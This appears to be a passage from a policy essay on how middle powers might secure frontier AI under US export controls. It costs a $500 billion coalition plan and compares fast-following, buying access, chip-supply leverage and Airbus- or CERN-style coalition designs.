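|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.25 | 2.25 |
| 12 months | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 18 months | 1.75 | 2.75 |

A follower can move faster than the leader because copying is quicker than inventing. The products that Mansfield studied took about 70% as long to imitate as to invent, so a follower copying at that rate would move about 1.4 times as fast as the leader. It would close a six-month gap within two years, but not a 12-month one. AI developers have sometimes copied much faster, as DeepSeek did with reasoning models, but a follower can't copy work that it has no way to observe.

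The 18-month figure is an assumption. European developers were 6 to 12 months behind at the end of 2025, but a new organisation would begin with no chips and no team. On its first day it could download an open-weight model about four months behind the frontier, but it would still lack the data, code and experience to train the next one.

### Leicht's $500 billion plan

Days after the June export controls began, Leicht (2026) estimated in *The Moonshot* that a coalition of liberal democracies could build a frontier developer for about $500 billion over four years. The developer would work like an American AI laboratory, but governments would supply most of the money.

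| Item | Cost over four years | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Main data centres | $275–300 billion | About 3 million Nvidia chips of the Blackwell generation, drawing 5–6 gigawatts |
| Temporary compute | $25 billion | Rented clusters and government supercomputers until the main data centres open |
| Energy | $13 billion | $3 billion for electricity, $10 billion for power plants and grids |
| Acquisitions | $25 billion | Roughly half of the members' existing AI companies, by value |
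| Staff | $65 billion | About 3,150 people |
| Foreign AI agents | $3 billion | Access for the first 18 months |
| Political support | $80 billion | Cheaper electricity, payments to host regions and to people who lose out |
| Total | $486–511 billion | |

Leicht calls the total an informed guess. Leicht claims no expertise on chips and data centres, the largest item, and warns that the numbers "might be off by a lot", but is fairly confident that their order of magnitude is right. The staff costs are also rough estimates, and they don't quite add up. The separate amounts come to $62.5 billion, including $10 billion for 150 senior researchers at $5–8 million a year each, but even at $8 million, four years of their pay would cost only $4.8 billion.

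Such slips hardly matter, because the data centres make up more than half the total cost. If they cost 50% more than Leicht expects, the total rises by about $140 billion, more than twice the staff budget.

Leicht's price for the data centres works out at $46–60 billion per gigawatt, close to what American companies expect to pay. According to *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026), OpenAI and its partners in the Stargate project plan to spend $500 billion on 10 gigawatts, or $50 billion per gigawatt. Leicht expects an inexperienced coalition to pay a premium, but these figures leave little room for one.

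Leicht's $3 billion electricity budget looks too small. Running five gigawatts constantly for a year would cost about $3.3 billion at 7.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, which is an American price. Negele and colleagues report that industrial electricity cost 158% more in the EU than in the US in 2023. Even several times Leicht's budget would be small compared with the cost of the chips.

### Whether 3 million chips would be enough

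A single training run uses only a small part of this budget. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the largest runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027 if development costs keep growing about 3.5-fold a year. Leicht wants far more compute because a laboratory also needs chips for experiments, for the later stages of training and for running its own AI agents. The few million dollars that people often quote for training a Chinese model exclude these other uses.

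Leicht based the estimate on the build-out that one major American laboratory had already scheduled. That benchmark has probably risen since June. By November, Anthropic had $895.4 billion in purchase and lease commitments and expected to pay another $150–175 billion for compute not included in that total, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). These are long-term commitments, and much of the compute will serve customers, so they are not directly comparable with a four-year research budget. But they suggest that 3 million chips may not match a leading laboratory by 2030.

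Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft made capital investments of more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). At that rate, they would spend as much as the coalition's four-year budget in about seven months. Leicht considers such comparisons misleading, because these companies need chips to serve billions of people and the coalition at first would not.

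OpenAI is a fairer comparison. Its costs in 2025 were $34 billion, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* by capefearadvisors, while the coalition would spend an average of $125 billion a year. The coalition would buy its chips outright, whereas OpenAI rents its compute, largely from Microsoft, which spreads the cost of the chips over several years. Even so, Leicht's budget is large enough for a serious attempt.

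### Buying chips from a rival

Chips and other computing equipment make up 70–80% of the capital cost of an AI data centre, according to two estimates cited in *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie study (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026). The coalition would therefore spend roughly $190–240 billion on equipment, most of it from Nvidia, an American company whose exports the US government can block. According to CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* (2026), it is hard to imagine any national compute project outside China being independent of American technology in the near term.

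Washington has let Nvidia sell chips to China, but Leicht doubts that this precedent would help the coalition. One argument for those sales is that China would otherwise develop better chips of its own. That argument is weaker for Europe, which would probably go without. A government that thought Fable 5 too dangerous for foreigners would also have little reason to help them build an equivalent.

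Nvidia would probably like to sell to the coalition, because it depends on a small number of very large customers. Leicht hopes the company would lobby Washington on the coalition's behalf, and the members could also threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment. Leicht also hopes that American officials would expect the project to fail and would not bother to stop it until the chips had arrived. The coalition would then have to convince its own finance ministers that the project will reach the frontier while Washington still expects it to fail.

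American permission to buy chips would not guarantee that a coalition could get enough of them. In June, Leicht doubted that 3 million suitable chips were available to buy. Even the richest customers face delays. In October, Microsoft cut its planned investment for 2026 by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering data centre capacity, according to Fitzgerald.

### Getting the data centres running

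Leicht expects a rudimentary first model within months of the first clusters starting up. If things go well, the project might deploy a frontier model about two years after launching.

Two years is very little time to build data centres. Phillips-Robins and colleagues, who work with Leicht at Carnegie, estimated how long a large AI data centre typically takes to go from approval to running its first chips.

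| Country | Months |
|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 22 |
| United States | 24 |
| United Kingdom | 34 |
| South Korea | 40 |
| Germany | 42 |

These estimates leave out early planning, permits and the roughly one year it takes to reach full capacity. At these speeds, a British, South Korean or German data centre approved on launch day would still be under construction two years later. Negele and colleagues put the average wait for approval in Europe at about four years.

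Determined governments can move much faster. Germany built liquefied natural gas terminals within ten months during the 2022 energy crisis, and Leicht sees this as evidence that Europe can build quickly when it has to. OpenAI got the first 147 megawatts of its Texas site running in 13 months. The coalition could also build mainly in Finland and Canada, which Phillips-Robins and colleagues rank close behind the United States as places for AI data centres. But every government that contributed money, including the slow ones, would want some of the construction at home.

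Delay is expensive even for a commercial data centre. In the Carnegie model, opening a 100-megawatt American site a year late reduces its lifetime value by $543 million, whereas doubling its electricity price reduces it by $441 million. At the same rate, a year's delay to 5–6 gigawatts of capacity would cost around $30 billion. The coalition could lose much more, because the leaders would keep improving in the meantime.

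Temporary compute would let the researchers start earlier. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month to rent xAI's Colossus cluster, so Leicht's $25 billion would rent a similar cluster for 20 months if one were available. Government supercomputers would add little. Britain's Isambard-AI draws about 5 megawatts, while a single frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on dependence on foreign AI.

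Chips are also useless without people who can train models on them. Leicht argued in *Datacenter Delusions* that many countries buying AI chips were not on track to use them well.

### Researchers and AI agents

The coalition would need people who have already trained frontier models. They would bring methods that their old employers never published, which Leicht describes as a more or less legal form of industrial espionage. Most of these people work in the United States. In 2022, continental Europe and Britain each employed only about 8% of the world's top AI researchers, according to Negele and colleagues.

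Leicht proposes that the coalition first hire about seven respected leaders, ideally citizens of member countries who now work in American laboratories, and pay them roughly $360 million each. These leaders would then recruit the rest of the team. The coalition would have to pay in cash because it could not offer shares likely to rise sharply in value. It would also have to compensate recruits for the shares they would lose by leaving their employers, which would cost at least $10 billion.

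Hiring will help less as AI takes over more of the research and laboratories increasingly keep their teams' work separate. A coalition would therefore gain more from starting early than from spending generously later.

AI agents could be even harder to get than researchers. Agents do much of the daily work in a leading laboratory, but Anthropic already restricts the use of its most advanced models for developing frontier language models. Leicht's $3 billion would buy about $630,000 worth of access a year for each member of staff, but only if someone agreed to sell it. OpenAI might sell access to distinguish itself from Anthropic, or a laboratory might accept a large contract because it doubted the project would succeed. The coalition could also offer to run a laboratory's agents on the coalition's own chips.

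Without good agents, the coalition would probably fall further behind. Suppose AI doubles the leader's pace while the coalition's stays the same. In two years, an 18-month gap would grow to 42 months, measured at the old pace. If open-weight agents made the coalition 1.5 times as fast, the gap would still grow to 30 months. Leicht expects the problem to ease once the project has trained its own agents, but the project has to get through the first year or two without them.

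### Security

Leicht prices the main data centres on the assumption that they are "somewhat secure", but the plan has no separate budget for security. It relies on the members' national security agencies to protect the project.

Keeping the model secure would be difficult, because the project would have offices and data centres in several countries and most of its staff would come from rival companies. A thief would need to find only one weak site to copy the model. The US government would also have a good reason to stop exporting chips to the coalition if it thought Chinese spies could get in. Concentrating the work in a few well-guarded places would help, but some member governments would then have less to show their voters.

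### Paying to stay at the frontier

Frontier models soon go out of date, and Leicht says the coalition's first would help for about three months, after which the coalition would need another. The $500 billion pays for reaching the frontier but doesn't cover the later models needed to stay there.

Data centre operators replace their chips and servers every three to six years. If the coalition's equipment lasted four years, replacing it would cost about $12–15 billion a quarter. Anthropic had $17 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026 but still made an operating loss (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). The coalition would therefore need revenue not far below Anthropic's just to replace its equipment, before paying salaries or buying additional chips.

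The coalition model's first customers would be the members' own governments and companies with strict security requirements. Leicht thinks governments might then have to push other domestic firms to use it, even where American models were available. This would do serious harm if the coalition's model were worse, because those firms would have to compete with foreign rivals that had better AI. If it were as good, it could win customers abroad who trusted neither the US nor China.

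Leicht compares the arrangement to Airbus, the European aircraft maker that governments supported for strategic reasons. The public would take the early risk and own the company. If it ended up worth half of Anthropic's June valuation, the members could recover nearly all their money on paper. But in the 80,000 Hours interview, Leicht was pessimistic about the commercial side, because Europe has found it harder to build successful software companies than big infrastructure. Leicht suggested that governments think of the project as something like an aircraft carrier, which nobody expects to make a profit.

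### How other late entrants have done

Anthropic is probably the best precedent for Leicht's plan. Former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021, and about three years later its Claude 3 Opus was competitive with OpenAI's GPT-4. This supports Leicht's emphasis on experienced researchers. But Anthropic also had American investors and unrestricted access to American chips, and reaching the frontier cost much less then.

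xAI shows that two years can be enough to get close. Elon Musk founded it in 2023, and in early 2025 it released Grok 3, which was close to the best models of the time. It did not keep up, and by June 2026 it was renting Colossus to Anthropic. A company with one of the world's largest clusters had found that a competitor could make better use of it.

Meta plans to invest $135–145 billion in 2026, more than the coalition would spend in an average year, although part of this supports its social networks and advertising. It has also offered researchers pay like that in Leicht's budget. Yet it is not one of the three leading developers, and in June Leicht described its AI laboratory as troubled by internal conflict. A coalition that combined leaders from several companies and countries could easily have the same problem.

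DeepSeek's R1 suggests that a coalition might get close to the frontier for much less than $500 billion. But DeepSeek could build on an idea that OpenAI had already shown to work, whereas a coalition trying to match the leaders' unreleased models would have much less to copy.

Mistral, the leading European developer, had worse models than DeepSeek in 2025 and charged more for them. Negele and colleagues report that it expected revenue of $60 million that year, while OpenAI's revenue had reached an annual rate of $10 billion by June. Mistral now also sells computing capacity and hosts other companies' models, which Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) takes as a sign of the pressure on a European developer that tries to compete alone. Leicht would have a coalition absorb Mistral's staff but not its management structure or name, because leading researchers would not want to join what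 they see as a failed competitor.

Anthropic is the only one of these five companies that has reached the frontier and stayed there. The others' difficulties suggest that two years is optimistic for an organisation that also has to satisfy a dozen or more governments, though they do not show that a coalition would fail.

### Betting on a different technical approach

A coalition could avoid the race for chips by looking for a better way to build AI. Leicht mentions two laboratories that are trying to do this. AMI, the computer scientist Yann LeCun's company, works on "world models", which learn to predict how their surroundings will change. LawZero, a non-profit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded, wants to build AI that can explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own.

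Research on new methods is attractive because a discovery could make much of the leaders' advantage obsolete. If a new method needed a hundredth of the compute, the United States could not stop the coalition by withholding chips. Middle powers also have excellent universities, and this research costs little compared with $500 billion.

Leicht still considers these bets long shots. A new method may not exist, or may not do well at the most important tasks. If one exists, a laboratory with more researchers and chips to test ideas seems more likely to find it. That advantage grows as AI takes over more of the research.

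A successful coalition might also struggle to keep its discovery to itself. OpenAI kept the main idea behind o1 secret for only about four months. An American laboratory that copied the coalition's method could run it on far more chips. To benefit for long, the coalition would need secrecy, a lot of compute, or a method that worked well with little compute.

Nobody has a good estimate of the odds. Suppose each bet costs $2 billion and has a 2% chance of reaching the frontier. Five independent bets would cost $10 billion and have about a 10% chance of at least one success, which is excellent value if the alternative is $500 billion. But raising the chance to one half would take about 34 bets, and in practice many would fail for the same reasons. A coalition should probably fund several such bets, as Leicht accepts, but it could not rely on them if it believed its independence required a frontier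 model.

### What delay costs

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Leicht said that starting six months later would add at least $100 billion to the price, and that by the time governments had agreed to pay $600 billion, the project would need something like $1 trillion. Chips would be scarcer, the leading developers' agents further ahead and the US government more alert. The interview was recorded on 19 June (Reed, 2026), so the six months are almost over. Leicht did not show how the estimate was made, but the growth of Anthropic's commitments makes a sharp rise plausible.

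Money may be less of a problem than time. A project that started in early 2027 would have a frontier model in early 2029 at the earliest. Lifland and colleagues expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, probably before most of the coalition's data centres could open. If research automation then made the leader ten times as fast, the coalition would have to move at 10.75 times the pre-automation pace to close an 18-month gap in two years.

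If Erdil is closer to the truth and full automation is more than a decade away, the coalition has time to build but less reason to hurry, because a lead of a few months would be worth much less. The project makes most sense if research automation comes after about 2029 and then gives the leader a very large advantage. That is possible, but the coalition would be spending half a trillion dollars on a narrow set of circumstances.

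### A plan, or proof that it will not happen

Leicht says the essay can be read either as a plan that officials could send to their superiors or as a *reductio ad absurdum*, showing that middle powers will never agree to everything that building their own frontier model would demand.

The plan is affordable. The EU, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together produce roughly a quarter of the world's output, so $125 billion a year would be about 0.4% of their combined GDP. Leicht points out that Germany has taken on special debt packages of a similar size. Leicht thinks that if frontier AI becomes essential and the United States cannot be trusted to share it, only a frontier model of their own would make these countries secure.

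The second reading is closer to what Leicht expects. Finance ministers would have to borrow enormous sums for a technical gamble with no clear business case. The United States could punish members through trade or security cooperation, or offer one of them a better deal to leave. Voters might turn against AI before the first model was ready, so Leicht sets aside $80 billion for what is "effectively a package of bribes". Leicht still prefers that allies supply data centres and industrial expertise in return for access to American models. Leicht would support the project only if that arrangement failed and governments became willing to pay.

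Other assessments are at least as sceptical. *Sovereign by necessity?* finds no country outside the United States and China on a credible path to independent frontier AI. Brookings thinks no coalition of middle powers could match American spending, and recommends focusing on industrial AI instead. Even that would probably cost several hundred billion dollars, while the most plausible European and national funding schemes could supply only tens of billions. If governments cannot raise enough for industrial AI, they are unlikely to fund Leicht's more ambitious option.

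The blogger guywj, in *The Future's Not Set*, praises Leicht's honesty about the cost but worries that such a complete argument could become an excuse for doing nothing. AI might also split into many specialised models, which would make a single bet on the frontier an expensive mistake. guywj would have the coalition first use its combined leverage to bargain for access, and build its own model only if that failed. But if Leicht is right about the cost of delay, a year of unsuccessful bargaining could add $200 billion or more to the price.

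## Cheaper strategies: following, buying and bargaining

A country that will not pay its share of a $500 billion frontier project has three cheaper options. It can maintain its own model a few months behind the frontier, buy the leader's models and deploy them quickly, or bargain for better terms using supplies that the leader needs.

### Following a few months behind

A fast follower is a developer that aims to stay a few months behind the frontier, mostly by copying what has worked for others. In *Three theses on AI value capture*, the economists Garicano and Saa-Requejo propose that middle powers jointly fund one and publish its models' weights.

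They argue that for most organisations a newer model adds little. A tax authority, for example, can already use existing models to find suspicious returns. It is held back by having to justify every decision in law and defend it on appeal, which a better model would not change. American hospitals had a similar experience with digital records. The government spent $27 billion on them from 2009, and more than a decade later doctors spent roughly half their day filling them in. *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, likewise considers near-frontier models good enough for most work in manufacturing, health care and shipping, though not for some military uses.

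A follower that charges low prices also limits what a monopolist can charge. In May, the Chinese open-weight model MiniMax M2.5 cost $1.15 per million output tokens, while Claude Opus 4.6 cost $25. However, Chinese models had lost some of their cost advantage by December.

Garicano and Saa-Requejo call a shared follower probably affordable but give no budget. Mistral's funding gives a rough idea of the cost. It raised €1.7 billion in September 2025 in a round led by ASML, according to *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026), and still trailed DeepSeek. A follower's costs would also keep rising. The cost of training a frontier model has grown by a factor of about 2.4 every year since 2016, and if a follower's budget had to grow at that rate, €1 billion a year would become €33 billion within four years.

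Many governments follow more cheaply by adapting someone else's model. In *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, consensusdrift counts four national projects that began building on Alibaba's Qwen in 2025, two in Thailand and one each in the United Arab Emirates and Uganda. These projects depend on Alibaba continuing to publish good models. As long as it does, a middle power that follows has to justify the cost by what it adds to a model it could download for free, which may not be much.

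### Whether a follower is ever useful

Leicht thinks followers solve the wrong problem. If Washington withholds the best models, a follower can no longer study or distil them, and its second-best models will be little help against rivals who have the best ones. If Washington keeps selling them, a country would do better to import them and spend its money on using them well. A follower that did all its own research would not need access to frontier models, but that would cost almost as much as running a frontier laboratory.

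The argument works well if access is either fully open or fully closed. But in *Cut Off*, Leicht expects something in between. New models would go first to American security agencies, then to trusted companies that can fix the flaws the models find, then to vetted firms, and to everyone else a few months later. Even then, ordinary customers might get only a limited product or too little computing time.

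A delay in public release does not by itself make a follower useful. Suppose the public gets each model four months late and a follower needs another four months to copy it. A country that relies on the follower would be eight months behind, compared with four months for a country that waits and buys the released model.

The case is different if the leader rations access to its AI. Suppose a health service needs 100 units of AI work but can buy only 40 from the leader. If a follower's model does the other 60 units 70% as well, the service gets the equivalent of 82 units instead of 40, provided it has its own chips to run that model.

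A follower is also useful if access stops suddenly, as it did in June. Leicht analyses each of the two cases as if governments knew it would happen, but a government choosing today has to prepare for both. A fallback could keep hospitals and tax offices running for the months it takes to negotiate or find another supplier. An already downloaded open-weight model would serve most of this purpose, so the case for paying for a new one depends on whether Chinese laboratories stop publishing models or governments refuse to trust Chinese models in sensitive systems.

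How much a lag matters also varies by industry. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Leicht accepted that if a new material takes 24 months to get into production anyway, discovering it a few months late hardly matters. A lag matters much more in cybersecurity. *Sovereign by necessity?* reports that in July the open model Kimi K3 could not take full control of the target program in any of 41 tests, while the best American models, with their safeguards switched off, did so in about 20. In *Against Comparative Advantage*, Dylan says a lag also matters in markets where a small lead quickly becomes a large one and established firms have little protection.

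Leicht's objection therefore rules out a follower as a substitute for the frontier, but not as a modest backup. Leicht accepts this, and has suggested that European allies could share Mistral as a fallback. The political danger is that a government that has paid for a national model may believe for years that it will soon reach the frontier.

An open follower could also annoy the US government. If it reliably published a model four months behind the frontier, American companies would have only four months to earn back their investment, and defenders would have the same time to fix any flaws the leader's model could exploit.

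### Buying access and using it

In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) argue that middle powers can still lead in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. Dean Ball has worked on AI policy at the White House.

A simple example illustrates Ding's point that wide adoption can outweigh having the newest model. Suppose the newest model raises a firm's output by 20% and a six-month-old one raises it by 15%. If a tenth of firms in one country use the newest model well, its output rises by 2%. If four-tenths of firms in another country use the older one, its output rises by 6%. The second country gains more as long as the older model brings more than a quarter of the newer one's benefit. That is easy at today's pace of progress, but would be much harder if six months brought several years' worth.

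In an essay from early 2026, Leicht distinguishes three ways in which a supplier of AI could harm its customers, each with its own remedy:

- It could raise prices or offer a worse product. Customers can protect themselves by using several suppliers and writing software that works with any of their models.
- It could cut back supply, for instance to free chips for its own research. Nobody can stockpile AI work, so customers need data centres in several places and under different owners.
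- It could cut them off. A country can keep secure computing capacity at home for essential uses and share a fallback model with allies, but cannot remove the risk.

Leicht proposes that countries secure reliable access by offering American developers computing capacity, which is what they lack most. The host country would provide land, permits and electricity for a data centre. In return, the developer would guarantee that the country's firms can buy any model on the American market at the same time as American firms. Leicht thinks a gigawatt of capacity within one to two years would be enough for such a deal.

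This is cheap for the host if the developer or a cloud company pays for the building and chips, which might cost around $50 billion. Selling electricity to the site at three cents per kilowatt-hour below the market price would cost the host about $260 million a year. If the developer broke its promise, the host could cut off the power, idling the data centre.

Few countries can build that fast, though. On the Carnegie estimates, the United Arab Emirates could make the offer today, but Britain would first have to cut its construction time by almost a third and Germany by more than 40%.

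A contract also can't stop the US government from restricting access. *Sovereign by necessity?* points out that customers in allied countries had no contractual remedy when the June order arrived. Developers with data centres abroad might win exceptions for ordinary commercial access by lobbying. For models that Washington considers dangerous, the host country would also have to meet American security standards and limit its ties to China.

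Governments can negotiate directly with Washington. In June, G7 leaders discussed giving "trusted partners" access to American AI models, according to The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*. But such deals tend to come with unrelated demands. A technology agreement between Britain and the United States stalled after American negotiators brought food standards into the talks. Even close cooperation on safety is uncertain. The Trump administration asked American developers not to give Britain's AI Security Institute new models before release, then reversed the request in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

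One proposal, published in Forethought's newsletter, is to invest in the developers in exchange for access. At Anthropic's June valuation, a 5% stake would cost about $48 billion, a tenth of the price of the frontier project. The money would not be lost if access failed, but a minority shareholder could not overrule an export order that blocked it.

Running models on home soil gives a country only limited independence. An American company has to obey Washington even when its model runs on servers abroad. An open-weight model on chips that the country owns would keep running through a cut-off, but the country would eventually need new chips. Japan's Noetra project, which is building models for robots and factories, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips. Brookings suggests that middle powers buy chips together and keep a reserve. This would give them more time, although stored chips soon fall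 behind newer ones.

### What to buy, and from whom

Supporters of adoption disagree about how good the models have to be. RUSI would have Britain and Canada deploy near-frontier models together, with joint purchasing and common standards. Leicht wants access to the best models, because AI could make competition so tight that firms with slightly worse tools lose whole markets, much as slightly slower traders already lose out in high-speed financial trading. RUSI's view fits most of today's economy better, since few firms have fully used even the older models. Leicht's view would become more convincing if AI started running companies instead of assisting the people in them.

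They also disagree about suppliers. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) argues that the right choice depends on the country. The United Arab Emirates has tied itself closely to the United States and received data centres and advanced models in return, but it has few alternatives if American priorities change. Japan combines American models and chips with its own systems, which makes switching easier but costs more and requires engineers who can integrate them. The paper recommends that such countries negotiate with substitute suppliers in advance and set money aside for a sudden change.

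Brookings wants governments to use their purchasing power to build up suppliers at home and in allied countries. Public authorities in the EU spend about €2 trillion a year on goods and services. Committing 1% of that to AI and robotics would create €20 billion of annual demand, twice the public money available for the EU's planned AI "gigafactories". Leicht fears that such preferences would force firms and officials to use inferior products. The two positions are closer than they sound, because Brookings would concentrate on hospitals, power grids and other critical systems, where control can matter more than quality. Extending the preference to every government office would be a mistake.

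### What middle powers could withhold

The United States designs the best AI chips but can't make them alone. The Dutch company ASML is the only producer of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which need mirrors that only the German company Zeiss makes. South Korean companies lead in high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need to work at full speed, and Japan supplies specialised materials and equipment.

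Leicht would use these supplies as a "coercion shield" for a frontier project. If Washington stopped Nvidia from selling chips to the coalition, the coalition would withhold machines, materials and memory. This would threaten Nvidia as much as the government, because Nvidia would lose its business without these supplies and has influence in Washington. Leicht thinks the demand is modest enough to succeed, since the United States would only have to allow a sale. guywj would use the same threat earlier, to bargain for access.

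How well this works depends on how soon the loss would hurt the leader and how long the leader would need to replace what it lost. The replacement times below are rough guesses.

| Supply | When the loss would hurt | Time to replace |
|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | Slowly, because existing machines keep working | Probably a decade or more |
| High-bandwidth memory | Within months, as stocks run out | Several years |
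| Specialised materials | Within weeks or months | Months for some, years for others |

China has been unable to buy EUV machines since 2019 and still has no equivalent in commercial use, which suggests how hard they are to replace. The United States would start from a better position, because an ASML subsidiary in California makes the light source. Memory would be easier to replace, since the American company Micron already makes it and would mainly need more factories.

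AI could shorten these times. Suppose a replacement for EUV takes six years to design and four to build and test. If AI sped up the design work tenfold, the total would fall from ten years to 4.6. A coalition may therefore lose leverage fastest when it most needs it.

Refusing to sell new EUV machines would also hurt Taiwan before it hurt the United States, because Taiwan's TSMC makes Nvidia's best chips. Withholding maintenance would take effect sooner, because existing machines need ASML's engineers to keep them running, but it would do even more damage to countries outside the dispute.

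### How the United States might retaliate

The best evidence comes from *Challenges to Chokepoints*, by Dylan, a former head of policy work at Britain's AI Security Institute. Dylan interviewed former senior American and Dutch officials about their negotiations between 2022 and 2024, when Washington wanted the Netherlands to stop ASML from selling some of its older machines to China.

The Dutch gained some time. They agreed to restrictions in January 2023 but did not introduce them until June, and China's share of ASML's sales doubled that year, from 14% to 29%. In October 2023, the United States extended its own rules to further ASML machines, and the Dutch later adopted matching rules. Washington could have acted sooner under its foreign direct product rule, which lets it control foreign goods made with American technology. The former American officials said they had held back mainly to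 preserve the alliance, and none mentioned fear of Dutch retaliation.

This is strong evidence that owning a vital company does not automatically bring influence, but weaker evidence about whether a threat would work, because the Dutch never made one. They were also alone, whereas a coalition could withhold several supplies at once. But the goodwill towards allies that protected the Dutch under President Biden might not protect anyone now.

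In an open conflict, Washington could stop American suppliers from selling parts to ASML. But then ASML couldn't make EUV machines for anyone, including the chipmakers that supply the United States. American officials would therefore have good reason to retaliate in other ways. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Leicht mentioned tariffs, intelligence sharing and support for Ukraine. The United States could also restrict cloud services, access to the dollar system or the AI models.

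Dylan concludes that a threat to cut off a supply works only if the leader can't easily replace it, if the cutoff would hurt the leader more than the country imposing it, and if that country can withstand retaliation for long enough. A united coalition would meet the first condition for EUV machines and might meet the second. The third is the hardest to meet, at least for European countries that depend on the American military.

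### Why the threat may work only once

guywj, in *The Limits of Leverage*, compares this kind of leverage to a bee sting, which a bee loses by using it. A leader that has suffered a shortage will pay almost any price to avoid another. When Japan restricted exports of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea in 2019, South Korea responded by building up its own suppliers, as Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, describes. ASML would also suffer, because it has few customers and improves its machines by working closely with them.

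Even a threat that nobody carries out can prompt the leader to look for substitutes, which would weaken the coalition's leverage. This is one reason to bargain quietly and to ask for things the leader can't easily take back, such as chips delivered up front. Those chips would keep working after the leverage is gone, when the leader might no longer honor a promise of future access.

Brookings rejects explicit threats and would rather make mutual dependence visible so that it encourages restraint. Forethought goes much further than Leicht. It argues that middle powers need a believable option of selling chips and machinery to China instead, because Washington can otherwise ignore them. This would give them more leverage, but it could destroy the alliances they were trying to improve and would leave them dependent on another superpower.

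Brookings' approach makes more sense while the leader is still selling its models, because a coalition then has a lot of trade to lose. If the leader refused to sell, the coalition would have less to lose and an open threat would become more reasonable. But the coalition would need to prepare the threat beforehand, while the leader still depended on the coalition's supplies.

### The strategies in three futures

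The table compares the strategies in a future where leads fade and in two where they last. Most countries could afford to combine buying with a small fallback model, and could use their supplies to get better contracts without threatening to cut anyone off.

| | Leads fade | Leads last and the leader sells access | Leads last and the leader refuses access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following | Works well, though free open models may do the same job | Limits prices and provides a backup, but firms that rely on it fall behind | Keeps basic services running while the gap grows |
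| Buying and adopting | Best choice: good models are cheap, and wide use decides who gains | Best choice, provided that prices and supply stay fair | Fails, except for models the country can run on its own chips |
| Bargaining | Hardly needed, and open threats would damage trade for little gain | Can secure better terms, especially if the threat stays in the background | The only one that might restore access, but it risks severe retaliation and may work only once |

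## How a coalition could be organised, and what exists

A coalition needs rules about who pays, who decides and who can use the results, whether it wants to build its own model or bargain for access to someone else's. It also has to hold together when whoever is ahead in AGI offers one member a better deal. Most proposals follow one of four designs.

| Design | Who joins | Who pays | Who controls the model | Who gets access |
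|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint company, like Airbus | Middle powers and their firms | Governments at first, customers later | Managers, under the owners | Paying customers, perhaps members first |
| Shared laboratory, like CERN | Middle powers | Governments, according to their income | A council of member states | Researchers and firms in member countries, or everyone |
| American-led bloc | The United States and its allies | Mostly American investors, and customers everywhere | American developers and the US government | Allies, as long as Washington agrees |
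| Body that includes the leaders, like Intelsat | The United States, possibly China, and others | Members, according to their use | Members, with more votes for larger investors | All members |

Middle powers could set up a joint company or laboratory without the United States or China. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) argues that these countries otherwise have to choose between depending on American or Chinese suppliers and falling behind in productivity and science.

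The blueprint, published by Oxford University's AI governance initiative, estimates that the United States has about 75% of the world's AI compute, China 15% and the EU 5%. It argues that Europe and other middle powers could still probably produce frontier models within a few years if they pooled their existing and planned data centres, although keeping up afterwards would probably take much more investment. Members could share pre-training, the expensive first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, and then adapt the result separately, so they would not have to agree on every feature of the finished model.

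Abecassis and colleagues are optimistic about talent, because 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. But this figure includes people who moved to the United States long ago, and citations are a poor guide to who can train a frontier model today. The blueprint mentions Airbus and CERN as precedents. Both succeeded, but they solved different problems and took longer than an AI coalition is likely to have.

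### A company like Airbus

In 1967, the French, German and British governments agreed to develop a large airliner together, because none of their manufacturers could compete with the Americans on its own. The airliner, the Airbus A300, entered service in 1974 and sold badly at first. Airbus first delivered more aircraft in a year than Boeing in 2003, 36 years after the agreement.

Governments lent Airbus much of the cost of developing each aircraft and recovered the money through a levy on every one sold. They took the risk that an aircraft would fail, but Airbus still had to persuade customers to choose it over a Boeing. An AI company funded this way, such as the one in Leicht's half-trillion-dollar plan, would also have to win customers from its competitors.

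Airbus also depended on its rival's home country. The first A300s flew with engines from General Electric, which was happy to have another customer. This is an encouraging precedent for a coalition that needs Nvidia's chips, but a limited one, because the US government did not regard airliner engines as the key to future power. In 2019, after a long dispute at the World Trade Organization, the United States retaliated over the Airbus subsidies with tariffs on $7.5 billion worth of European goods.

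The comparison with Airbus is limited because aircraft stay competitive for much longer than AI models. The A320 entered service in 1988, and updated versions still sell well, so Airbus could recover its costs over decades. Leicht expects the coalition's first frontier model to be useful for about three months. Airbus also took seven years to reach the market and another 29 to overtake Boeing. An AI developer that slow would never catch up unless AI progress slowed a great deal.

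### A laboratory like CERN

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, was much faster. The physicist Louis de Broglie proposed a joint European laboratory in 1949, and twelve countries signed its founding convention in 1953. In 1959, ten years after the proposal and six after the signing, CERN switched on what was briefly the world's most powerful particle accelerator.

CERN's members pay roughly in proportion to their national income, and each has one vote. Countries cooperated fairly easily because nobody expected to make money from the results. CERN's convention requires it to publish its work and forbids research for military purposes. Publishing does not hurt particle physicists, but it would give an AI laboratory's discoveries to its rivals.

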